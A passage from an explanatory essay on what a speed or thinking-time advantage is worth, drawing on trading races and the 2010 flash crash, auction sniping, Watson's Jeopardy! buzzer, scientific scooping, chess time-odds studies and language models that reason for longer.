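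That is plausible, but the same explanation would fit any amount of rejection. Budish also helped to write both the proposal and the estimate of its savings. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years before switching to continuous trading in 2020. Several other exchanges have preferred a speed bump, a short delay on all orders or certain kinds of order. If the delay applies to orders that accept an offer but not to cancellations, the trader who made the offer gets a head start in withdrawing it. Regulators have ruled on several such proposals but have not broadly agreed on what to do about fast trading.

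### Fast programs that earned less

In laboratory markets, researchers can change the speed of some traders while keeping the rules the same. In a typical experiment, each seller learns privately what a unit costs them, and each buyer learns privately what a unit is worth to them. Traders can post or accept prices at any time, and their profit is the difference between the price and their own cost or value. Economists call a market efficient when the traders together earn nearly all the profit available.

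IBM researchers ran the first such experiment with both people and programs in 2001. Most of their programs paused for a second between attempts to trade, and they consistently earned more than the people did. Markets that mixed people and programs were less efficient than markets with only one or the other.

*Too Fast Too Furious* (Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, 2012) tested a newer trading strategy at two speeds, one faster than any person could manage and one close to human pace. Markets with the slow programs were more efficient and settled better at the price where supply meets demand. This doesn't show that speed hurt the fast traders, because a fast trader can make the whole market work worse and still take a larger share of the remaining gains.

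Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023), in *Speed traps*, directly measured what traders earned. They recruited 746 students in Wuhan and had them trade with each other or with programs that acted about once a second or about once every five seconds. In some markets, each side had three people and three programs. In others, people were on one side and programs on the other, and the number of sellers was six, two or one.

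The fast programs did better than people only as buyers in the evenly mixed markets, and even there the advantage may have been small. In an earlier version of the paper, *Speed Traps* (2020), fast programs in the mixed markets took 49.96 percent of the available profit and people took 48.97 percent. When the programs were slow, they took 47.34 percent and people took 51.05 percent.

The fast programs did worst as a single seller facing six buyers, where they should have been strongest. A single seller can hold out for a high price, and in this experiment could in theory earn 1,870 of the 2,110 points available, compared with 1,060 for six competing sellers. But the fast programs conceded too quickly and sold many units for little more than the lowest price they could accept, so the human buyers got most of the profit. Slow programs in the same position did about as well as people, and sometimes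 better.

Haste could cost a seller money. Suppose a seller cuts its price by 1 each time it acts and finds no buyer. If buyers wait half a minute, a seller that acts every second will cut its price by 30, while one that acts every five seconds will cut it by only 6.

However, the fast programs adjusted their prices after a rejected offer, and the slow ones did not. That difference, rather than speed, may explain why the slow programs did well. The fast programs also improved with practice, though people kept their lead in most conditions. Other experiments suggest that speed helps. Peng and colleagues cite one in which faster programs were better at profiting from price differences between separate markets, a task much closer to the London races. In the 2020 version of their own study, people with quicker reactions earned more.

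The fast programs' strategy hurt them because it made another concession at every extra chance to act. They had ten chances in the time the slow programs had two, but no better judgement about how to use them. A fast trader with better judgement could have waited. A faster mind of the kind Bostrom describes could use the extra time to decide whether to act at all.

### When everyone is faster than the supervisors

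On 6 May 2010, major American share indices fell about 6 percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Peng and colleagues describe the trigger of this "flash crash" as a single large sell order executed by a trading program. According to the report by the two American market regulators, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, an investment company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

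That instruction works well if high volume means many willing buyers. But the fast firms that bought the contracts quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. If such reselling doubles a minute's volume from 10,000 contracts to 20,000, the program doubles its sales from 900 to 1,800, although no new buyer has appeared. The extra sales lower the price and lead to more reselling, which raises the volume again.

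An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange finally stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause was too short for people to discuss what to do, but it was long enough to break the loop. Buyers returned when trading reopened, and the price began to recover. The programs had been responding to each other much faster than anyone could work out what was happening, and their speed made the mistake grow. Speed didn't make any of them an obvious winner, and many fast firms stopped trading altogether.

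Much smaller crashes happen far more often. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than a second and a half. To count as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times in a row and lose more than 0.8 percent. They note that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in danger. They argue that at these time scales the market becomes a contest between machines only.

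Their price records don't show who was trading, so the cause of the crashes is harder to establish than their number. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) examined similar events and mainly blamed American trading rules, in particular a type of order that lets a trader sweep through all the offers on one exchange without stopping for better prices elsewhere. If they are right, the rules contributed heavily to these crashes too. But laboratory evidence suggests that automation also plays some part. In an experimental market that Peng and colleagues cite, flash crashes occurred mostly when programs were trading.

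In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batching should make small crashes less likely. More traders would be willing to post large offers if they didn't fear losing races, and a sudden order would then move the price less. They added that continuous trading rests on an implicit assumption that computers are infinitely fast. If a million messages about one share arrived at the same instant, the exchange would have to process them one at a time while traders acted on outdated prices. Batches lasting a tenth of a second would give the computers time to catch up, but would be too short for people to step in, since a simple human reaction takes twice as long.

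### Selling a head start

Some blockchain networks, which keep shared records of payments and trades, have tried another rule. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used to process transactions in the order they arrived, and traders raced to get their messages in first, much as they do in London. In April 2025 it began to auction a speed advantage. Every minute, traders can submit sealed bids for the next minute's "express lane". The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. During the minute they have won, the network delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds.

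Suppose the head start is worth $50 to one trader and $40 to another, and each bids that amount. The first trader wins and pays $40, so most of the value goes to the network. In the London system, traders might have spent the same money on cables and engineers. But the slower traders are no better off, since somebody still gets to their stale prices first.

Arbitrum's rule also lets a trader act first without being fast, by buying a head start instead of building faster equipment. The network sells this advantage by the minute to the highest bidder. The head start is 200 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than the usual winning margin in London, so a winning bidder with mediocre equipment can beat a rival with the best equipment in the world.

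### Traders that read before they act

Trading programs built on language models are too slow for any of these races. Even at 750 tokens a second, the speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, a model takes 1.3 milliseconds to write one token, more than 130 times the usual winning margin in London. In that time it has usually not finished a word of its reasoning. In a 100-millisecond batch auction, it could write 75 tokens, perhaps two or three sentences.

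In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 studies of such systems and related tools. A typical system reads news, company reports and price charts, recalls similar cases and reasons about them before placing an order. Some divide the work among several copies of a model with different roles, which adds delay when one copy has to wait for another's answer. Xia and colleagues list latency among the main bottlenecks.

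These systems are meant to profit from interpreting information well rather than from reacting to it first. When a central bank announces a new interest rate, every fast program can read the number, and the obvious trades will be gone before a model that spends ten seconds on it can act. But the bank may also publish 40 pages of minutes whose meaning people argue about for days, and a trader who understands them better can make money long after the obvious trades are gone. It is still hard to judge whether language models do this reliably, because only 47 of the 80 systems that the survey counts as properly tested come with an explicit account of trading costs. Those costs can easily turn a strategy that looks profitable into one that loses money.

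Slow reasoning can also prepare fast action. Some systems in the survey use a language model to invent trading signals and write them as code. The model can spend all night writing the signals and testing them on past prices. The next morning, the code can run without the model, on hardware as fast as anyone else's.

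## Bids, answers and discoveries: how much the first one takes

On the London Stock Exchange, a lead of a few millionths of a second can win all of an offer whose price is out of date. Few other contests reward such a small lead so heavily. In some online auctions, bidding last is an advantage, and a scientist who publishes second still gets a good part of the credit.

### Bidding in the last seconds

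Around 2000, eBay and Amazon ran very similar auctions. Bidders entered the most they would pay, and the site bid for them, going one small step above the next-highest bid. eBay advised customers to enter their true maximum early and leave it there, but many waited until the final seconds to bid, which is called sniping.

eBay closed each auction at a fixed time, while Amazon extended any auction that received a bid in its last ten minutes, until ten minutes had passed without a new bid.

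Suppose Anna would pay up to $100 for a camera. Ben would pay up to $90, but he has entered only $50 and plans to raise his bid whenever someone passes it. If Anna enters $100 early, Ben keeps raising his bid until he reaches $90, and she pays about $91. If she enters $100 five seconds before eBay's closing time, Ben can't react and she pays about $51. She would get the camera at that price even if Ben had been willing to pay $120. On Amazon, her late bid would give Ben at least ten more minutes to respond, so she would gain nothing by waiting.

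Sniping works because the bid comes too late for a rival to answer. Anna can choose her bid days ahead and let a program send it, so she doesn't have to think quickly. If Ben needs 20 seconds to notice her bid and type a new one, she can bid at any point in the last 20 seconds. If he uses software that responds in a tenth of a second, she has to bid in the last tenth of a second. Ben could also have protected himself without being fast, by entering his full $90 at the start. The site would then have raised his bid for him, and Anna would have paid $91 whenever she bid.

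Entering a maximum bid early can reveal knowledge that a bidder wants to hide. When a well-known antiques dealer bids on a vase, other bidders may conclude that it is genuine and valuable. Bidding at the last moment gives them no time to use that information.

Sniping can also be profitable when every bidder is experienced. Suppose two collectors both value a coin at $100, and bidding starts at $1. If they bid early, they push the price up to about $100 and neither gains. If both wait until the last seconds, and each late bid has a 10 percent chance of arriving too late, each collector has a 9 percent chance of being the only bidder and paying $1. That chance is worth about $9 to each of them, at the seller's expense. Amazon's rule prevents this, because any late bid that arrives gives the other collector another chance to bid.

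*Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared 240 auctions on eBay with 240 on Amazon, half of each for computers and half for antiques. On eBay, 40 percent of the computer auctions and 59 percent of the antiques auctions had a bid in the last five minutes, against about 3 percent of each kind on Amazon. Bids came in during the last minute in 89 of the eBay auctions and one of the Amazon auctions. More experienced bidders bid later on eBay but somewhat earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they were learning when to bid under each site's ending rule.

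The two sites may have attracted different kinds of people. To rule this out, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth ran laboratory auctions under both rules (*An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, 2005). They found that the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference in late bidding.

Bidding last doesn't guarantee winning. In 12 of the 29 eBay auctions with a bid in the last ten seconds, someone who had bid earlier won. Late bids also sometimes fail to arrive. Esnipe, a service that placed late bids automatically, reported that 4.5 percent of its bids failed in September 2000.

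In *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, Ely and Hossain (2009) measured the gain from sniping by bidding on newly released DVDs on eBay, early in some auctions and late in others. Late bidding produced a small but statistically significant increase in their surplus, the difference between what an item is worth to the buyer and the price they pay. They explain the results with a model in which many auctions run at once. Someone who loses one copy of a DVD can bid on another, so an early bid is less likely to start a bidding war. Sniping may be worth more for a rare antique, which has no second copy.

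Sniping can also drive customers away from the auction site. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015) found in *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?* that new eBay buyers who lost to a sniper were 4 to 18 percent less likely to return.

### Sealed tenders

Governments and companies often buy through sealed tenders. Bidders submit their offers by a deadline, and the buyer then opens them all and picks the best. As in a batch auction, bidding first gives no advantage, and bidders can't respond to rivals' offers because they can't see them.

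A faster mind can still think longer before the deadline. Suppose two firms compete to build a bridge, the lowest price wins, and each firm bids the cost of the cheapest design it has found. The slower firm has time to work out 10 designs. With a speed ratio of 10, the faster firm can work out 100. If both firms' designs are equally good on average, each of the 110 designs is equally likely to be the cheapest:

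chance that the faster firm wins = speed ratio ÷ (speed ratio + 1) = 10 ÷ 11 ≈ 91 percent

With a ratio of 1.1, the faster firm works out 11 designs and wins only 52 percent of the time. With the same ratio, it would win every race to submit the first acceptable bid.

With twice as long before the deadline, the firms in this example work out 20 and 200 designs, and the faster one still wins 91 percent of the time. But the difference between their bids shrinks. If the designs' costs are spread evenly between £10 million and £20 million, the average gap between the firms' best designs falls from about £810,000 to £430,000. A buyer who also cared about reliability might then choose the slower firm.

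### Watson and the buzzer

In February 2011, the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* broadcast a match between IBM's computer system Watson and two of the show's greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. After two games, Watson had $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600.

The host reads each clue aloud while the players see it on a screen. When he finishes, an operator switches on the buzzers and a light comes on to show that players can press. The first to press answers. A correct answer earns the clue's dollar value, while a wrong one loses the same amount and gives the others a chance to answer. Anyone who presses too early can't buzz again for about a quarter of a second.

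Watson received each clue as text when it appeared on the screen and an electronic signal when the light came on. It then pressed a real button with a robotic finger, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*. An IBM spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011) that the show had insisted on a physical button to make the match as fair as possible.

When Watson was confident, it could press its buzzer within 10 milliseconds of the signal light, according to *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011). A person who waits for the light needs about 200 milliseconds, so Jennings and Rutter had to anticipate it. Both were very good at this and sometimes buzzed with almost no delay, but to beat a confident Watson they had to press in the first 10 milliseconds after the light came on.

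Suppose a champion aims for the middle of that window, and the timing of their presses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. About 8 percent of the presses beat Watson, while 46 percent come too early. Watson took longer when its confidence in an answer was lower. If Watson took 100 milliseconds, the same champion would beat it about half the time.

Watson's advantage came from how quickly and consistently it could press the button, and had little to do with how fast it thought. Every player could think while the host was reading, and finding the answer a second before he finished was no better than finding it just in time. TIME's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson* quotes Jennings as saying that "the buzzer is all" for anyone trying to win on the show.

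In one round of 30 clues, Watson beat the others to the buzzer 24 times. To see how much that could matter, suppose three players each know 70 percent of the answers, independently of one another, and never answer wrongly. If they are equally fast, each wins about 9.7 of 30 clues. If one of them always buzzes first when they know the answer, that player wins 21 and the others about 4 each. The fast player would need to know only about 31 percent of the answers to win as many clues as each of the others, who know 70 percent.

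So the buzzer alone could have given Watson a large lead over two people who knew just as much. But a fast buzzer is useless without good answers:

average gain per buzz = clue value × (2 × chance of being right − 1)

On a $1,000 clue, a player who is right 90 percent of the time gains $800 on average, one who is right half the time gains nothing, and one who is right 40 percent of the time loses $200. Any computer could have pressed the button quickly, but getting Watson's answers to a competitive level took two dozen IBM researchers four years, as Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) describe in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*.

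A wrong answer can even help the next player. Tesauro and colleagues give the example of a clue about a university in New Jersey, where the only plausible answers are probably Princeton and Rutgers. If the first player wrongly says Princeton, the second can confidently say Rutgers.

Watson's speed didn't guarantee that it would win. At the end of the first day, Watson was tied with Rutter at $5,000. On certain clues, called Daily Doubles, only the player who picked the clue can answer, and that player chooses how much to bet. IBM's researchers told Markoff that if Jennings had won another important Daily Double late in the match, the outcome might have depended on the final clue. Everyone has 30 seconds to write an answer to that clue, so buzzer speed doesn't matter. Watson got the final clue of the first game wrong, answering Toronto when the category was U.S. cities.

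We can't tell from the score how much of Watson's win came from speed and how much from knowledge. A better test would pick who answers at random from the players who buzzed within, say, half a second of the light. If Watson still won easily, we could attribute most of its success to knowledge and betting.

 The buzzer probably turned what would have been a close match into an easy win.

### Coming second in science

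Scientists often worry about being scooped, which happens when a rival publishes the same discovery first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much scientists lose when this happens in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each finished structure in a shared database, which keeps it secret until publication. The database therefore shows when two teams had independently finished the same work before either result was public.

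Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. In one of them, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited its structure a week before a team in Leiden. The Irvine structure became public nine weeks before the Leiden one, so most of the final lead came after both teams had deposited their structures. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

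On average, scooped projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published than the winners, which had a publication rate of 88 percent. Their chance of appearing in one of the ten leading journals was 6 points lower than the winners' 32 percent. They also received 21 percent fewer citations, so the winner received about 56 percent of the pair's citations.

When both papers were published in ranked journals, the scooped one received about 16 percent fewer citations. The difference fell to 4 percent after Hill and Stein controlled for the journal each paper appeared in, so editors and reviewers seem to care more about who was first than readers do.

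The size of the lead matters too. Papers released within a month of each other received about the same number of citations, while a paper released eight months after the first received about half as many. Some of that gap may be because weaker projects take longer to publish. Reputation can matter more than being first. A well-known team that beat a little-known one took 65 percent of the citations, but a little-known team that beat a well-known one took only 46 percent.

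Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine being scooped on a very promising project. The last column of the table covers the races most like that scenario.

| | Scientists' estimate | All projects | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

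Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not." But the scientists may have been thinking of rivals whose work overlapped with theirs in ways the database doesn't record. Losing a race may also affect a career for years. In the five years after being scooped, scientists received 20 percent fewer citations to their other work, and those early in their careers received 34 percent fewer.

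These figures measure what being first is worth, not how often a faster thinker would be first. Hill and Stein chose races whose order was hard to predict, and much of it depended on luck and journal delays. Experiments also take time, however fast the researchers think.

### What racing does to the work

A scientist who keeps checking a result makes it better but risks being beaten by a rival. Hill and Stein (2025) predicted in a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, that the most promising projects would attract the most rivals and so be the most rushed. They used what was known about each protein beforehand to estimate how many citations its structure would receive. Projects with estimates near the top were finished more than two months faster than those near the bottom, and the quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

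The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to map many structures and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that the difficulty of working on important proteins may not be the only reason for the pattern. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers were told to expect. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

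Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment, at a cost of around $120,000 for a typical structure. A team that thinks faster could do more of its checks and still finish first, as long as the checks don't require growing another crystal.

Journals could reduce the rush by giving the second team more credit, and *PLoS Biology* already considers scooped papers. But if total credit is fixed, the first team would get less. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, notes that researchers might then invest less in starting projects, which could outweigh the gain in quality.

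The table compares these contests with the share-trading races in London.

| Contest | Rule | Margin needed | Share taken by the first | Is a small speed edge enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London share trading | First order to arrive trades | Usually 5–10 microseconds | The whole stale offer | Yes |
| Contract for the first acceptable bid | First acceptable bid wins | Any lead | Everything | Yes |
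| eBay auction | Highest bid at a fixed closing time wins | Late enough that rivals can't respond | Nothing for bidding first; a small gain for bidding last in the DVD test | Only against rivals who would have raised their bids |
| Amazon auction | Late bids extend the auction | None that helps, if rivals respond within ten minutes | Nothing | No |
| Sealed tender | Best offer by the deadline wins | None | Nothing for bidding first | Rarely; a ratio of 1.1 wins 52% in the bridge example |
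| *Jeopardy!* clue | First to buzz after the light answers | Any lead; a confident Watson buzzed in as little as 10 milliseconds | The clue's full value, won or lost | Yes for one clue, if the answer is right; not for a whole match |
| Protein structure | First to publish gets priority | More than a month before citations differ much | About 56% of citations on average | Usually not; a short lead earns little extra credit |

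## What extra thinking time buys

In the bridge tender, the faster firm gained nothing by bidding early, but it could work out more designs before the deadline. The value of this kind of advantage depends on how much results improve with extra thinking time. Chess programs are well suited to measuring this, because a program can play a copy of itself that has twice as long to think, which keeps the quality of thought the same on both sides.

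### How much a doubling is worth

The Elo scale turns a difference in rating into an expected score, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating advantage ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings can each expect to score 50 percent. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent can expect 64 percent, and one rated 200 points higher can expect 76 percent.

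Rebel's *time odds matches*, from a chess-programming website, reports thousands of games in which programs played against themselves with different amounts of time.

| Thinking time | Gain for Stockfish 14 | Gain for Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 seconds | 37 points | 55 points |
| From 2 to 4 seconds | 35 | 47 |
| From 4 to 8 seconds | 15 | 44 |
| From 8 to 16 seconds | 27 | 34 |
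| From 1 to 16 seconds | 114 | 180 |

With sixteen times as long to think, Stockfish should score about 66 percent and Komodo about 74 percent. Komodo's gains shrink steadily, while Stockfish's are more uneven, which may be partly due to chance.

An older version of Komodo gained much more from its first doublings of thinking time, 144 points and then 133, according to *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a computer-chess forum. At the longest time limits in the same experiment, doubling the time from about 25 to 50 seconds a move increased the average search depth only from 28.0 to 29.9 moves, counting both players' moves. The number of possible positions multiplies with every move ahead, so doubling the time adds only a couple of moves to the search. A participant in another thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, adds that a program changes its choice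 of move less often the longer it has been thinking.

### A speed ratio of ten

Suppose that every doubling of thinking time is worth 60 points. A mind with a speed ratio of 10 has log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 doublings more than its opponent:

rating advantage = 60 × 3.32 ≈ 199 points

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−199 ÷ 400)) ≈ 76 percent

Now suppose instead that the first doubling is worth 60 points and each further doubling is worth 15 percent less than the one before, which is close to Komodo's pattern in the table. The gains then add up to:

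rating advantage = (60 ÷ 0.15) × (1 − 0.85^doublings)

| Speed ratio | Constant gains: advantage | Constant gains: score | Shrinking gains: advantage | Shrinking gains: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 59% | 60 | 59% |
| 10 | 199 | 76% | 167 | 72% |
| 100 | 399 | 91% | 264 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 598 | 97% | 321 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,196 | 99.9% | 384 | 90% |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 100% | 400 | 91% |

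Which assumption is right hardly matters at a ratio of 10, but it matters a lot at a ratio of a million. If the gains stay constant, the faster side wins almost every game, but if they shrink, the slower side still scores about one point in eleven, even against an infinitely fast opponent. We can't determine from measurements over four doublings which pattern would hold over twenty.

If each doubling of thinking time gains less than the last, the faster side's advantage also depends on how much time the slower side has. Suppose both players get sixteen times as long for the game. The speed ratio is still 10, but both players now get the most valuable doublings, so the faster side's advantage falls from 167 points to 87 and its expected score from 72 to 62 percent.

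### Draws and solved games

In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn never to lose, so a mind a million times faster gains nothing by thinking longer against a careful opponent. Chess is far too complicated to solve in this way, but the best programs now make so few mistakes that many of their games end in draws. This limits how much the faster side can score:

highest possible score = 1 − (share of games drawn ÷ 2)

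If 80 percent of games are drawn however long the faster side thinks, that side can score at most 60 percent, which corresponds to an advantage of only 70 rating points. Even so small an advantage can be close to decisive over a match if the slower side can only draw. If the faster side wins the other 20 percent of games, it has an 89 percent chance of winning a ten-game match and otherwise draws it.

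Uri Blass, a regular poster on the forum, claims that doubling a program's speed used to gain about 70 points and now gains top programs almost nothing. Blass gives no measurements, and Rebel's figures for Stockfish are small but clearly above zero. In *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos estimated the rating at which Komodo would draw every game against itself and gain nothing from a doubling. He later withdrew some of his more general claims about how ratings, draws and thinking time are related. Even so, extra time gains little once a player's moves are nearly perfect, because few mistakes are left to prevent.

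### Kasparov with a fraction of the time

People may gain less from extra time than programs do because they choose which moves to consider in a different way. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) studied world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing four to eight strong opponents at once in matches against national teams. He had to divide his time between the boards, so he had far less time per move than his opponents, yet he played only slightly worse than in ordinary tournaments.

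*Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003) reports that his median performance was 2,682 points with four more matches included. If we take 2,750 as his normal level at the time, he lost about 70 points. If each doubling of thinking time is worth 60 points, he should have lost 155 by playing with a sixth of the time. But the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points, so the true loss could easily have been larger or smaller.

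Gobet attributes the small loss to pattern recognition. Grandmasters have learned so many typical positions that good moves come to mind almost at once, and they look ahead mostly to check them. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot concluded that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Other psychologists have argued that faster play weakens grandmasters' performance more than Gobet and Simon suggest, because grandmasters make more blunders in rapid games.

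### Starting without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself. Versions trained to play with a handicap start without a knight, a rook or even the queen, and still often beat grandmasters. These matches show how large a handicap better play can overcome, and how that changes when the human players get more time.

In November 2025, 19 strong players met in Jerusalem to play such games with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at the speed of blitz chess, in which a whole game lasts a few minutes, while playing up to 12 opponents at once on a home computer. The humans had an extra piece and much more time, but they lost most of the games in which Leela started without a rook, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The table also includes matches that the chess-program developer Larry Kaufman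 describes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Queen | Bullet, even faster than blitz | Drew the match |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
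| Alexei Sarana, a top player | Knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Won 12.5–0.5 |
| Levy Rozman, international master | Queen | 5 minutes + 3 seconds | Lost 2–3 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds, with Leela at blitz speed | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

By March 2026 the project had also offered $300 to the first titled player with a blitz rating above 2,500 to outscore Leela over 30 games in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight (Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026)).

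The two groups in the last rows of the table differ in strength, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Adjusted for its opponents' ratings, Leela's performance without a rook was 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 in the long games, so the humans gained almost 600 points from the extra time. Over a 40-move game, the longer time limit gives a player about 25 times as much time, or 4.7 doublings, so each doubling was worth about 125 points. That is more than twice what Komodo gained from any doubling in Rebel's games.

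This doesn't fit well with Kasparov's small losses. One likely reason is that he still had some time to think on each move, while a blitz player has only a few seconds, and the first doublings of thinking time help the most. The positions were also unusually difficult, because Leela's moves keep the game complicated. Leela Chess Zero reports that most losses came from tactics that a master can usually spot with enough time. The 600-point figure is also probably a little high. Most of the Jerusalem players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings. The usual estimate for the difference between blitz and long games is about 500 points.

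By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, a fair opponent in long games would be an international master rated about 2,400 if Leela gives up a rook, or a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 if Leela gives up a knight. With 45 minutes instead of 90, each opponent would need to be rated about 100 points higher. So halving the time at this slower pace lowers people's playing strength by an estimated 100 points or so.

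### Training instead of searching

A player can also improve before the contest begins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, the first to connect their two sides of the board wins, and there are no draws.

Jones compared the computing power used for training, which adjusts a program's neural network before any match, with the computing power used for search, which looks ahead from the current position during a match. A program with ten times as much training could play as well with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, it could examine 32 positions before each move and match a less trained program that examined 480.

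This gives a slower player a way to compete, because it can train beforehand and use that training in every later game. But if preparation time is limited too, a faster mind can fit in more training as well as more search. In Jones's games, the gains from extra search levelled off for any one trained program, and no program could do better than perfect play.

A program still far from perfect play won roughly two thirds of its games against a version with half as much training. Jones compares this to a game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, so a player who draws twice as many wins two thirds of the time. The same rule applied in the bridge tender, where a firm with ten times as many designs won ten times out of eleven. Under this rule, every doubling adds 120 Elo points. Jones calls the resemblance a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. *AlphaZero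 Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, so the general pattern isn't unique to Hex.

### Why a hundred slow minds may not match a fast one

Adding more thinkers can't always make up for slower thinking, even when it gives both sides the same throughput. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps and a person needs a minute for each. A side with 100 people and a side with a single mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would both have a throughput of 100 steps a minute.

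| Problem | 100 people | One mind, 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps are independent | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 500 independent steps, then 500 that must follow one another | 8 hours 25 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Every step needs the result of the one before | 16 hours 40 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the deadline is eight hours away, the people miss it on two of the three problems. Adding another thousand people would not help, because 500 serial steps alone take 8 hours 20 minutes.

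*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. Several people can fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but extra people don't help much with a hard one, because each square depends on others. It isn't always obvious which problems are serial. For example, 500 people can add up 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, even though the task looks like a chain of 999 additions that must be done in order.

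Computer scientists call a problem parallel if a reasonable number of workers can solve it in a number of rounds that grows very slowly with its size. More exactly, a circuit must be able to solve a problem of size N with a depth of at most a power of log N and a width of at most a power of N. Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and width is the number of steps done at once. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it needs more depth than this.

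One of their examples is Rule 110, which uses eight simple rules to determine each row of on-or-off cells from the row before. Nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth row without working through the earlier ones, and most computer scientists believe no efficient one exists, although they have not proved it. Liu and colleagues argue that predicting the collisions of many moving bodies, making long sequences of decisions and solving mathematical problems are serial in the same sense.

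They also accept that the argument has limits. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and many cases in practice may be easier to divide. A parallel method may also give an approximate answer that is good enough. A group can sometimes work on every possible result of a step before it knows which one is right, as the company in an earlier example did when it ran 255 experiments at once instead of 8 in a row. The number of workers needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this works for eight steps but not for a thousand.

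### When models reason for longer

Language models can be used to test serial thinking because they can use the same number of tokens in two ways. A model can write one long chain of reasoning, in which later steps build on earlier ones, or it can write many short chains separately and take a vote, choosing the most common answer. Liu and colleagues cite results in which long chains did better than voting with the same number of tokens on four sets of mathematical problems. On difficult science questions, adding more votes eventually stopped helping, but longer reasoning continued to help until the model ran out of room for more text.

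A faster model can often use its extra time well, but longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked leading models of the time very simple questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but they inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code, between the description and the question.

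With little or no reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly. When it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent on questions containing irrelevant mathematics and to about 80 percent on those containing irrelevant code. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant details. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved on the questions with irrelevant code when the model was told to reason more.

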